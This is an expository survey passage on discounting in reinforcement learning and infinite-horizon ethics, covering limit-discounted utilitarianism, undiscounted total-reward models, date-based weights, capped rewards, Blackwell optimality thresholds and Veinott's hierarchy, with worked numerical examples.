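Jonsson and Voorneveld developed the compensation principle in ethics, to compare futures with infinitely many generations. Here u_t is the welfare of generation t, and the swapping condition means that every generation counts equally. They apply the formula for 0-discount optimality to these welfare streams and call the result limit-discounted utilitarianism.

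If one stream is at least as good as another under von Weizsäcker's or Gale's rule, it is also at least as good under limit-discounted utilitarianism. Limit-discounted utilitarianism also ranks streams that those rules leave unranked, though it sometimes turns a strict preference into a tie. Suppose generations 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on have a welfare of 1, and all the others have 0. If we delay this stream by one generation, the original's running total is ahead by 1 after each of those generations and equal the rest of the time. Gale's rule ranks the original strictly higher, but the two streams tie under limit-discounted utilitarianism because the original is ahead so rarely that its long-run average lead is zero.

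A more contested pair is 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Several authors have argued that these should tie, since swapping each generation with its neighbour turns one into the other. Under limit-discounted utilitarianism, the first stream is better by 1/2. Jonsson and Voorneveld defend this result because a tie would conflict with either the improvement condition or the same-start condition. If the first stream is u, the second is (0, u). If they tied, then by the same-start condition, putting a 0 in front of both would make (0, u) tie with (0, 0, u). So u would tie with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which violates the improvement condition because u is better for the first generation and equal for all the others.

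The swapping condition covers exchanges among any finite number of generations, but not all infinite rearrangements. A reader of *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post about Jonsson's theorem, objected that 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … can be reordered into 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …. The reader accepted the method for moments in time, which come in a natural order, but not for infinitely many people with no such order. This seems to restrict the method's use in ethics, but it does not affect a single agent collecting rewards one after another.

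### How much the theorem covers

According to *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, earlier criteria failed on simple pairs of streams, and no one had a good reason to think that a decision-maker would never meet such pairs. Limit-discounted utilitarianism can compare all streams from stationary policies in a finite MDP. The post suggests that these may be the only streams anyone needs to compare in practice, because a person has finitely many neurons and so can be in only finitely many states during any interval of time.

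This argument is too quick, because an agent with a finite brain can still face an MDP with infinitely many states. Enjoyment of the cake depends on how much is left, and that amount can take infinitely many values even if the eater can distinguish only a few of them. The post itself also notes that an MDP has fixed payoffs, whereas we might learn, for example, that insects are more conscious than we thought, and then want to give their suffering more weight. One reader suggested a model in which the agent's beliefs about rewards are part of the state. Such a model can represent learning, but it usually has infinitely many states, so the theorem no longer applies. The post also expresses hope for a criterion that could rank any two streams a computer can generate, but impossibility results are an obstacle to rankings that broad.

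The sharpest criticism in the discussion was that the method neglects the distant future. The same reader pointed out that with a discount factor γ, rewards after some date add almost nothing to the total. One reward stream could then be far better than another forever after that date and still rank lower because it was slightly worse before.

This criticism holds for any fixed γ, but limit-discounted utilitarianism takes the limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose one stream is worse than another by 1 at each of the first n steps and better by 1 at every step after that. The discounted difference is (2γⁿ − 1)/(1−γ), which is positive whenever γⁿ is greater than 1/2. For n = 1,000, γ must be above about 0.9993, and for n = 1,000,000, above about 0.9999993. For any n, the difference is positive for every γ close enough to 1, so limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks the stream that is better in the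 long run higher. The post's author at first accepted the criticism but withdrew that reply after Jonsson pointed out the error.

A critic could more reasonably complain that the method gives too much weight to the distant future. Because it always ranks a higher average reward first, it favours giving up a million units now for a gain of one thousandth of a unit per step forever, although the running total takes a billion steps to recover. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the process will last that long.

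## The case for making the total finite without a constant discount factor

A finite total lets us rank policies directly, without taking a limit or comparing running totals. A constant discount factor is only one way to get a finite total. The task can end, the weights on later rewards can shrink more slowly than under a constant factor, or the environment can limit the total reward it ever gives. None of these needs γ, but someone may then have to choose the ending, the weights or the scale of the rewards.

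### Letting the task end

Georgiev and colleagues give their robot a termination action that keeps it at its goal at no further cost. As in the goal-reaching task described at the start, the undiscounted total is then finite as long as the robot is certain to reach the goal.

If a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each docking attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the expected total penalty is 10. But suppose every route carries a 1% risk of ending in a ditch, where the robot receives a penalty of 1 per step forever. The expected total is then infinite for every route, so short and long routes rank equally.

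Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, list three older models with undiscounted totals:

- In the stochastic shortest path model, there is a single final state, and some policy is certain to reach it from anywhere.
- In the positive model, total gains are finite, and every state offers an action that brings no loss.
- In the negative model, no reward is positive, and some policy has a finite total from every state.

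In the negative model, a policy that avoids the end may accumulate an infinite loss, but this is harmless because the policy ranks last. Avoiding the end is a problem when it brings positive rewards. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for each lap of a loop, it never has a reason to finish, and policies can again tie with infinite totals.

Where zero lies on the reward scale can determine whether an agent does better by avoiding the end of a task. Suppose a robot can finish in three steps or in five and receives a reward of −1 per step, so the totals are −3 and −5. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 3 and 5, so the slower route becomes the better one. In a task that never ends, the same change adds 2/(1−γ) to every discounted total and doesn't affect their order. If the negative rewards represent time or energy used, zero has a natural meaning, and relying on the ending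 does remove an arbitrary choice. If a designer made up the rewards, the designer also has to choose a suitable zero point.

### When looping costs less than arriving

The corridor robot that pushes against a wall forever at γ = 0.9 is an example from Georgiev and colleagues' case against discounting in tasks with a goal. Pushing forever costs 1/(1−γ), and the trip to position 5 costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. These costs are equal at γ ≈ 0.916, and below that the robot stays at the wall. More generally, if one lap of an N-step loop has a discounted cost of c, looping forever costs c/(1−γᴺ), which may be less than the cost of the best route to the goal. Georgiev and colleagues prove that in any problem with both a route to the goal and a loop the robot can enter, some choice of positive costs and discount factor makes the robot loop forever.

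This proves that the failure is possible, not that it is common. It cannot happen if every step has the same penalty, because a route to the goal then has a smaller total penalty than an endless series of steps. The loop must have a smaller penalty per step than at least part of the route. That is plausible in robotics, though, since standing still usually takes less energy than moving.

Minimising the average cost per step instead requires choosing a bonus for reaching the goal. Suppose the robot receives a bonus b each time it reaches the goal and then returns to the start. One route takes 10 steps and costs 10 in total, another takes 4 steps and costs 16, and the robot can also circle forever at a cost of 0.5 per step. The 10-step route reaches the goal at the lowest total cost, and its average cost with the bonus is (10 − b)/10. This is the lowest average only if b is between 5 and 20.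 If b is below 5, circling has a lower average. If b is above 20, the 4-step route, which averages (16 − b)/4, is better because collecting the bonus more often outweighs the route's higher cost.

### When putting off the end is free

Undiscounted totals can be hard to optimize even if they are finite for every policy. In Lee and Ryu's example, an agent in one state can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of −1. Always staying is best and gives a total of 0. If the agent leaves with any positive probability p at each step, it eventually leaves, so its total is −1 however small p is. The total jumps from −1 to 0 only when p reaches zero, so an algorithm that improves a policy by small changes has no slope to follow. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total is −p/(1−γ(1−p)), which is about −0.09 at p = 0.001 and approaches 0 smoothly as p shrinks.

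In another state of the same example, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1. Both actions have an optimal value of 1, because an agent that stays now can still leave later. An agent that always picks an action with the highest value may therefore stay forever and receive nothing, like Hutter's agent that always waits to cash in. Q-learning could find the correct values and still produce a useless policy. With any γ below 1, staying for one step before leaving is worth γ, so leaving at once is strictly better.

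Lee and Ryu avoid both problems by using policy gradient methods and considering only policies that give every action a positive probability, as neural-network policies usually do. The same states are transient under all such policies, meaning that the agent eventually leaves them for good. Only these states contribute to the total, because a non-zero expected reward in a state that the agent revisits forever would make its total gains or losses infinite.

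Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities among the transient states alone. The matrix I − T has an inverse, although I − P does not, and the policy's totals are (I − T)⁻¹r. For example, if the agent earns 1 per step in some state, stays there with probability 0.9, and earns nothing after leaving, its total is 1/(1−0.9) = 10. The 0.9 appears where a discount factor would, but it comes from the task and the policy.

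The same inverse gives the expected number of visits to each transient state. Lee and Ryu use these numbers, instead of the discounted visit frequencies of earlier theory, to work out how to change the policy. They prove that natural policy gradient, a standard method, converges. With a constant step size, the shortfall after k updates is at most proportional to 1/(k+1). With suitably growing steps, it shrinks by a constant factor per update, but setting those steps requires a quantity the learner may not know. These results fill a gap between theory and practice, since much language-model training already uses γ = 1.

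The restriction on policies can exclude the best policy. In the state where leaving gives a reward of −1, every policy the algorithm considers has a total of −1, while the best policy has a total of 0. Lee and Ryu prove that this gap disappears if no reward is negative, and their two main test problems, small grids with 16 and 21 states, meet that condition. Their proofs also assume a separate table entry for each state and action.

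The number of samples needed to estimate a policy's action values also depends on a time scale, the policy's half-life. This is the number of steps after which the agent has at least an even chance of having left the transient states, wherever it started. The number of samples grows with the cube of the half-life, just as the discounted sample bound from earlier grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ). No one chooses the half-life, but a learner needs some idea of it to decide how long each simulated run should be.

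### Totals that ignore timing

Finite totals can also tie. In Dewanto and Gallagher's example, two routes both earn a total reward of 2. Suppose the first route gives 2 immediately and the second gives 1 and then 1. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ, so discounting favours the first route at every γ below 1. Dewanto and Gallagher call the total "underselective" because it misses this difference. A finer criterion in the same family as 0-discount optimality divides the difference between the discounted values by 1−γ before taking the limit. The result is (1−γ)/(1−γ) = 1, so this criterion also favours the first route.

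The tie is probably not a defect. Under Jonsson's swapping condition, a reward of 1 now is exactly as good as a reward of 1 at the next step. If we add another 1 now to both streams, his adding condition implies that (2, 0) is exactly as good as (1, 1). Someone who wants (2, 0) to rank higher prefers earlier rewards, and could include a small penalty for delay in the rewards themselves.

### Weights that fade more slowly

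Many continuing tasks have no end to put in the model. For these, Hutter gives each date k its own weight γₖ, where the weights have a finite sum, and defines the value from date k onwards as

Vₖ = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …)/Γₖ,

where Γₖ = γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + … is the remaining weight. Dividing by Γₖ keeps values at different dates on the same scale. Geometric discounting is the case γₖ = γᵏ. Another case is a fixed lifetime, with a weight of 1 up to some last step and 0 afterwards, which *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses for simplicity. There the free choice is the length of the lifetime.

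Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that carry half of the remaining weight. For quadratic weights, 1/(k(k+1)), each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the sum from date k onwards is 1/k. Half of that, 1/(2k), remains at date 2k, so the horizon at date k is k steps. For the weights he calls harmonic, 1/(k ln²k), the remaining weight is about 1/ln k, which halves by date k² because the logarithm has doubled.

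| Weights | Remaining weight at age k | Horizon at age 100 | Horizon at age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 20 × 0.95ᵏ | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1/k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmonic | about 1/ln k | about 10,000 | about 1 million |

With quadratic weights, no one has to decide in advance whether a task requires looking ten steps ahead or ten million. Suppose the workshop uses them and can install its new machine at any date. If it starts at date k, it earns 1 per step until then, nothing for ten steps, and 2 per step from date k + 10. Compared with keeping the old machine forever, this changes the value by 2/(k+10) − 1/k, which is negative before date 10 and largest at date 24, so the workshop starts installation at date 24. If installation takes a hundred steps, the best date is 241. However long installation takes, it becomes worthwhile at some date, whereas an agent with a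 constant γ of 0.95 would never start the hundred-step installation.

The workshop also keeps to its plan, because each weight is attached to a fixed date. At date 24, later dates still have the same weights relative to one another as they had at date 1. If the quadratic weights depended on delay instead, the workshop could change its plan, like the person choosing between 10 and 11 pounds.

Installing the machine at date 1 instead of date 24 would eventually make the running total permanently higher by 23, so the overtaking criterion favours installing it at once. The decision also depends on when the clock starts, since a workshop that began counting 23 steps earlier would install the machine now.

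The rate at which the weights fade must also be chosen. With weights of k^(−1−ε), the horizon is roughly (2^(1/ε) − 1) × k, which is k for ε = 1 and 3k for ε = 0.5. Hutter recommends quadratic weights (ε = 1) because they need no preset time scale, and remarks that people of age k seem to plan for perhaps the next k years. That supports a horizon proportional to age but does not determine the proportion. Choosing a starting date and an exponent thus replaces choosing a discount factor, but the choice is less harmful because the workshop eventually installs the new machine for any positive ε.

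Dewanto and Gallagher set such weights aside because the weights lack mathematical advantages of geometric discounting, such as splitting a policy's value into gain, bias and a remainder. With these weights, the best action may also depend on the date as well as the state, as it does in the workshop, so a stationary policy may no longer be optimal.

### When discounted value and average reward agree

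Hutter also proves a theorem that holds for every bounded reward stream and all weights that never increase. If the average of the first m rewards has a limit as m grows, and the future value Vₖ has a limit as k grows, then the two limits are equal.

The running average and Vₖ may each fail to converge. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of 1/2, but with geometric weights Vₖ alternates between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ), or 0.526 and 0.474 at γ = 0.9. With quadratic weights, Vₖ converges to 1/2 because the growing horizon covers more and more of the pattern. Roughly, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, Vₖ converges whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average roughly follows the converse rule and converges whenever Vₖ does. Quadratic weights meet both conditions. With harmonic weights, Vₖ converges to 1/2 for the stream whose blocks of ones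 and zeros keep doubling in length, although the running average never converges.

The theorem compares two measures of the same stream and does not imply that the same policy is best under both. At γ = 0.9, the workshop keeps its old machine forever and both measures have a limit of 1, although both limits would be 2 with the new machine. For each stream, the two measures converge to the same value in the distant future, but the discounting workshop makes its decision before the ten lost steps.

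### Weights for an agent that has to learn

The choice of weights also affects what an agent can learn. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) look for a single agent that learns to do well in every deterministic environment a computer program could generate. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its future value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero, which allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

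Provably, no agent meets the strong standard under any computable discount. With a constant γ, some agent meets the weak standard, though no deterministic program can implement it. With quadratic weights, no agent meets even the weak standard.

The difference comes from how long the agent must explore. Lattimore and Hutter's successful agent explores in random bursts whose length grows with the logarithm of its age. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but the share of its time they take up shrinks toward zero. With quadratic weights, the horizon at step t is t, so it grows faster than the bursts.

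Suppose the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 1/4. In a second environment that looks the same at first, choosing "down" from some late step t until step 2t unlocks a reward of 1 per step from then on. At step t, the rewards before and after step 2t carry equal weight, so unlocking the higher reward is worth 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8, compared with 1/2 for "up". To rule out the second environment, the agent would have to keep testing "down" from ever later steps, and each test would take up half of all the steps the agent had taken by the end of that test.

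This is weaker evidence for geometric discounting than it may seem, because at γ = 0.9 a reward that takes a thousand steps of testing to find is worth practically nothing, so an agent that never finds it still counts as optimal. Quadratic weights do better in narrower classes of problems. Hutter reports that they let an agent learn to act optimally in bandit problems, where any constant γ can leave it stuck with an inferior machine.

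More recent theory still favours short horizons. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results for a general learning agent to other date-based weights only if they shrink faster than geometric ones. Quadratic weights shrink too slowly, because each is k/(k+2) times the one before, and that ratio approaches 1.

### Capping what the environment can pay

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter leave the weights to the environment. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they score an agent π by its expected undiscounted totals in all computable environments whose rewards have a bounded sum, for example at most 1:

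Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about 0.001, and a 20-bit one about 0.000001. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) presents these weights as a form of Occam's razor, and the measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

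*A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) explains that capping the total reward makes it possible to compare performance over a potentially infinite number of steps. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes this approach as leaving any discounting to the environments, which can have different time scales. For example, one environment may give all its reward at the first step, while another may give a reward of 1 at step one million to an agent that has acted well until then.

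An ordinary continuing task does not satisfy the cap, however. The workshop's old machine earns 1 per step forever, so we have to shrink its rewards to meet the cap. *Universal Intelligence* suggests geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to do this. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) mentions another option, keeping the nth reward between −2^(−n) and 2^(−n). If we multiply the workshop's nth reward by 2^(−n), this has the same effect as setting γ to 1/2, and the workshop never buys the new machine. If we multiply it by 1/(n(n+1)) instead, the workshop buys the machine at step 24. Both versions satisfy the cap once we halve all the rewards, so we still have to choose how to scale the rewards, in place of choosing γ.

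The cap also rules out comparing policies by average reward. If no reward is negative and the total never exceeds 1, every policy has a long-run average of zero. The cap does not make learning easier either. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their negative results still hold when capped totals replace discounting, but their positive result does not. They call this unfortunate, because the cap would have avoided the need to choose a discount function.

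K(μ) also depends on a choice of programming language (formally, a universal Turing machine), because the language affects the length of the shortest program. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* calls this choice "highly nontrivial". A language with a short command for "wait a million steps" gives more weight to environments with that delay, so the choice of language can influence how much long delays count, as γ does in a discounted sum.

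## Whether a discount factor close enough to one settles the matter

Replacing a constant discount factor usually means choosing something else, such as a weighting or a reward scale. A compromise is to keep the constant factor and its convergence guarantees, but set it so close to 1 that it no longer affects which policy ranks highest. A finite MDP always has some γ below 1 that is high enough, but it is much harder to say which one.

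### Why a high enough value exists

Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, outline the proof that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1:

1. Under a stationary policy, the discounted values solve the linear equations (I − γP)v = r. Cramer's rule, which solves linear equations with determinants, gives each state's value as one polynomial in γ divided by another.
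2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero for every γ or zero for only finitely many.
3. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and at least one of them is optimal for each γ. There are therefore finitely many values of γ at which any two of them change places.
4. Above the last of these values, the order never changes again. A policy that is optimal anywhere between that value and 1 is optimal throughout.

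In the workshop example, the two machines change places only at about 0.933, so installing the new one is Blackwell optimal.

Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood (1966) with observing that the range of γ splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. A policy can be optimal in one interval, suboptimal in the next, and optimal again in a later one. Suppose an agent can take rewards of 4 now and 10 two steps later, or a single reward of 13 after one step. The difference in discounted value is 4 − 13γ + 10γ², which is zero at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, so the first option is better below 0.5 and above 0.8, and the second is better in between.

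| Discount factor | Split payment | Single payment | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | split |
| 0.7 | 8.9 | 9.1 | single |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 11.7 | split |

Without discounting, the split payment is worth 14 and the single payment 13, so raising γ from 0.4 to 0.7 turns a right choice into a wrong one. Stopping once further increases in γ no longer change the policy is also unsafe. Someone who raised γ from 0.55 to 0.75 would find the single payment ahead at every value and might stop there.

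The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor γ above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. It can be higher than the discount factor from which the Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal. For example, the reward stream 1, 0, 4 is worth (1 − 2γ)² more than the stream 0, 4, 0. This difference is never negative, so the first stream is optimal at every γ. But the two tie at γ = 0.5, where a program could return either, so the threshold is 0.5.

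The proof requires finitely many candidate policies. Pitera and Stettner note that Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist when there are infinitely many states. Hutter's agent that can cash in only once is an example, because its best stopping date keeps getting later as γ rises.

The proof also fails for an agent that dislikes risk. Pitera and Stettner study an agent that scores a random total S by (1/c) ln E[e^(cS)], where a negative c penalises uncertainty. Discounting shrinks the rewards still to come, which has the same effect as moving c towards zero. The agent therefore becomes less cautious over time, and its best action in a given state can depend on the date. Step 3 no longer works because there are infinitely many date-dependent policies. A weaker result holds if any state can follow any other at every step. For each date, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule the agent uses on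 that date would give the best long-run risk-adjusted average if kept forever, though how close γ must be depends on the date.

### Veinott's hierarchy

The average reward g and the bias h are only the first two terms in an expansion of a policy's discounted value near γ = 1. In 1969 Arthur Veinott built a sequence of criteria on the full expansion. If we write ρ for the interest rate (1−γ)/γ, the expansion is

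γv = g/ρ + h + ρy₁ + ρ²y₂ + …

As γ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and each term becomes negligible next to the one before it. To compare two policies for γ close to 1, we therefore compare g, then h if they tie, then y₁, and so on.

*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes what the later terms measure. The term y₁ is the policy's bias if the reward in each state were −h, y₂ is its bias if the reward were −y₁, and so on. In a task that ends, h is the reward still to come, so y₁ is higher for a policy that collects its rewards sooner. For example, receiving 2 at once gives y₁ = −2, while receiving 1 and then 1 gives y₁ = −(2 + 1) = −3.

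Veinott's criterion of order n takes a policy's discounted value minus any other policy's, divides it by (1−γ)ⁿ, and requires that the result not approach a negative limit as γ approaches one. Order −1 is average reward and order 0 is 0-discount optimality. A policy that is optimal at every order is Blackwell optimal, and Veinott showed that it is enough to check orders up to the number of states. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, show that when all transitions are deterministic, the number of orders to check grows only roughly with the square root of the number of states.

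Two streams can tie for several orders. The streams 1, 0, 3, 0 and 0, 3, 0, 1 both total 4, and their discounted values differ by 1 − 3γ + 3γ² − γ³ = (1−γ)³. They tie up to order 2, and the first stream is better at order 3. The first stream also has the higher discounted value at every γ below 1, but at γ = 0.999 the difference is a billionth, too small to register in seven-digit arithmetic when the totals are almost 4. For this reason, Dewanto and Gallagher say that γ should be above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1, with an upper limit that depends on the computer.

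However, missing the first stream loses no undiscounted reward. Orders above 0 distinguish only between policies with the same average and the same bias, and they can do this by favouring earlier rewards, as with the two routes that both earn 2. Blackwell optimality therefore keeps a slight preference for earlier rewards, and someone without that preference can stop at order 0.

### No fixed value suits every task

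In the two-choice problem from Naik and colleagues, suppose that both choices start a five-step loop back to the same state. One loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the other gives 2 on its fifth. The averages are 0.2 and 0.4 per step, and the discounted values are

1/(1−γ⁵) and 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵).

The larger reward is worth more after discounting only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, so γ must be above 0.841. This threshold rises as the loops get longer, provided the larger reward still comes on the last step.

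| Steps in each loop | Blackwell threshold | Effective horizon at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.841 | 6.3 steps |
| 100 | 0.993 | 143 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1,442 steps |

A researcher who always sets γ to 0.99 gets the five-step problem right and the other two wrong. The required horizon is roughly 1.44 times the length of the loop, so someone who knows how long rewards can be delayed could choose a large enough γ for these problems.

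How close γ must be to one can depend on the rewards as well as the length of the delay. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward x per step or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 per step. Staying has the higher discounted value whenever x is greater than γᴴ. With H = 100, the agent walks only if γ is above about 0.955 when x = 0.01, or about 0.9989 when x = 0.9. For any fixed γ below one, the agent stays if the walk is long enough. At γ = 0.99, it prefers 0.01 per step to 1 per step if the better place is 459 or more steps away.

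Denis adds that knowing the threshold may not be enough for an algorithm that finds only approximately optimal policies. With x = 0.01, H = 100 and γ = 0.96, which is just above the threshold, staying has a value of 0.25 and walking 0.42, while the highest possible value is 25. An algorithm that guarantees a value within 0.2 of the best could therefore return the policy of staying, which earns a hundredth of the best average reward. Raising γ to 0.99 fixes this example, because the values become 1 and 36.6.

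Naik and colleagues object that such a margin is hard to provide in practice. The threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a learner does not know in advance, and most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. Finding the best policy for each γ as γ rises leads to a Blackwell-optimal policy, but the learner must solve a series of increasingly difficult problems.

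### How high the threshold can be

No threshold for the discount factor γ below one is high enough for every problem with a given number of states. Suppose an agent can choose between receiving 1 at every step and receiving nothing at the first step but 1 + x at every later one, where x is positive. The second option has the larger discounted sum only if γ is greater than 1/(1+x), which is about 0.999 for x = 0.001 and approaches 1 as x shrinks.

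Allamigeon and colleagues therefore assume that all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and that all transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. With n states, they prove that the effective horizon at the threshold is at most about

4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where the last factor is the largest binomial coefficient for n+1. It grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

The proof compares only policies that differ in a single state. For each such pair, a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients determines which policy is better, and the Blackwell threshold corresponds to a root of one of these polynomials. If no coefficient is larger than H in absolute value, every positive root is at least 1/(2H), a result that goes back to Cauchy. After dividing out any factors of ρ, the constant term is a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. When ρ is below 1/(2H),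 the remaining terms add up to less than 1 in absolute value and cannot cancel the constant term. Earlier proofs compared all pairs of policies, which led to polynomials of about twice the degree and much larger coefficients.

The factor Mⁿ⁻¹ is unavoidable. One of the hard cases in the paper is a lottery, described here with the signs arranged so that higher numbers are better. At each step the agent can rest for a reward of 0 or enter for a reward of −1. To win, it must pass n−1 stages in a row, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends it back to the start. A win gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With 10 states and M = 10, each entry wins with probability one in a billion. Entering repeatedly has a long-run average reward of 1, compared with 0 for resting, but a discounting agent enters only if its effective horizon is longer than about a billion steps. The general bound for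 problems of this size is about 1.8 trillion steps.

On average, the agent loses about a billion in reward before it starts to receive 1 per step. A very high threshold can therefore count as much against the undiscounted ranking, which always puts a higher average first, as against discounting.

Chance is essential to the lottery. In deterministic problems, where each action always leads to the same next state, the bounds are much lower.

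| Type of problem | Horizon that is always enough | Horizon that some problems need |
|---|---|---|
| With chance | about 4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) | (2W−1) × Mⁿ⁻¹ |
| Deterministic, with W fixed | on the order of exp(c√n log n) | on the order of exp(c′(n log n)^(1/3)) |

Here c and c′ are positive constants. Earlier hard cases, published in 2013 and 2025, needed horizons that grew like 2^(n/3). These horizons can eventually exceed the deterministic limit of exp(c√n log n) because those cases involve chance. For 30 states, 2^(n/3) is about 1,000, while the lottery with M = 2 needs a horizon of over 500 million steps.

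The deterministic hard cases come from polynomials with a root very close to 1. One action earns nothing, and the other starts a loop whose rewards are the polynomial's coefficients. The agent should start the loop exactly when the polynomial is positive at γ. For example, a loop with rewards of 4, −13 and 10 is worth starting when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8.

Both rows of the table leave a gap. For problems involving chance, the gap is the binomial factor. For deterministic problems, no one knows whether the exponent grows more like the cube root or the square root of n. Allamigeon and colleagues expect this to be difficult to settle because it depends on an open question about polynomials.

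Someone who wants only the best average reward, or the best bias among policies with that average, can use a lower γ in deterministic problems. For 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the paper's bounds give horizons of about 670,000 steps for average reward and 16 million for bias. These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular problem may need a much shorter horizon. Still, relying on the average-reward guarantee means planning for over four million sweeps of value iteration to cut the error a thousandfold. In problems with randomness, seeking only the best average reward may not allow a lower γ, because the two policies in the lottery differ in their average rewards.

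### When a lower value works better

A discount factor that is too low can lead to a much worse policy. Suppose 0.99 is high enough for a task with rewards between 0 and 1, but someone uses 0.9. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value of any reward stream by between 0 and 1/(1−0.99) − 1/(1−0.9) = 90. Measured at 0.99, the policy chosen at 0.9 therefore falls short of the best policy by at most 90, and the highest possible value is 100.

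This bound is weak, but it cannot be improved much. Suppose an agent must choose between a stream that gives a reward of 1 for seven steps and then nothing, and one that gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.9 the streams are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so by that measure the agent's choice loses 86.4. If the agent had planned with 0.989, its loss measured at 0.99 would be at most about 9.1.

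Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found that an artificially low γ can significantly improve results on some problems, such as the game Tetris, when values are only approximate. Researchers had generally assumed that a low γ speeds up convergence but worsens the solution.

One explanation is that a high γ magnifies errors. If every value estimate is within e of the truth, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate can lose up to 2γe/(1−γ), which is 198e at γ = 0.99 and 18e at 0.9. Using 0.9 also adds the possible loss of 90 from before, so its total bound is 90 + 18e. This is lower than 198e only if e is above 0.5. At that point both bounds are at least 99 out of 100, which is too high to be much use.

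Petrik and Scherrer likewise conclude that the standard error bounds are too loose to explain the improvement fully. They derive tighter bounds for tasks with only occasional rewards, such as Tetris, and these support a large gain from lowering γ. The best γ for an imperfect algorithm can therefore be below the threshold that an exact solution would need.

### Learning the policy from data

The threshold is also hard to estimate from experience. An example from Boone and Tuynman has a single unknown number, θ, and amounts to two rooms:

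- In room 1, staying pays 2, and moving to room 2 pays 0.
- In room 2, staying pays 2 + θ, and moving to room 1 pays 3.

The agent should settle in room 2 if θ is positive and in room 1 if θ is negative. If θ is zero, both rooms have the same average reward, but room 1 is still the better place to settle, because an agent that starts in room 2 collects a reward of 3 on the way there, and one that starts in room 1 avoids a step with no reward.

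For positive θ, a discounting agent in room 1 moves only if γ is greater than 2/(2+θ). With θ = 0.001, that requires an effective horizon of about 2,000 steps, and the horizon grows without limit as θ shrinks. At θ = 0, however, settling in room 1 is optimal for every γ, so the threshold drops to 0. An agent whose data cannot rule out arbitrarily small positive values of θ therefore cannot choose a γ below 1 that is sure to be large enough.

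Solving the estimated problem exactly does not work either. The observed rewards contain noise with variance 1, so after t observations the estimate of θ is typically off by about 1/√t. If θ is zero, the estimate is positive about half the time no matter how much data the agent has, and whenever it is positive the agent would wrongly prefer room 2.

Boone and Tuynman solve this with an algorithm that treats policies as tied when they differ by less than a tolerance of t^(−1/4) after t observations, and then compares the tied policies at the next order of Veinott's hierarchy. After 10,000 observations, the typical error is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.1. If θ is zero, the error becomes small relative to the tolerance, so the agent recognises the tie and settles in room 1. If θ is 0.05, the tolerance falls below it after 160,000 observations, and the agent switches to room 2. Boone and Tuynman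 prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy approaches zero at any chosen order of the hierarchy, and for Blackwell optimality, provided the agent can get from every state to every other.

The agent may still never be able to confirm that it is right. Suppose it stops and reports, with 95% confidence, that room 1 is best because θ is zero. If θ were positive but tiny, the same data would be almost as likely, and the agent would give the same report and be wrong. An algorithm that must meet its confidence level for every θ can therefore never stop when θ is zero.

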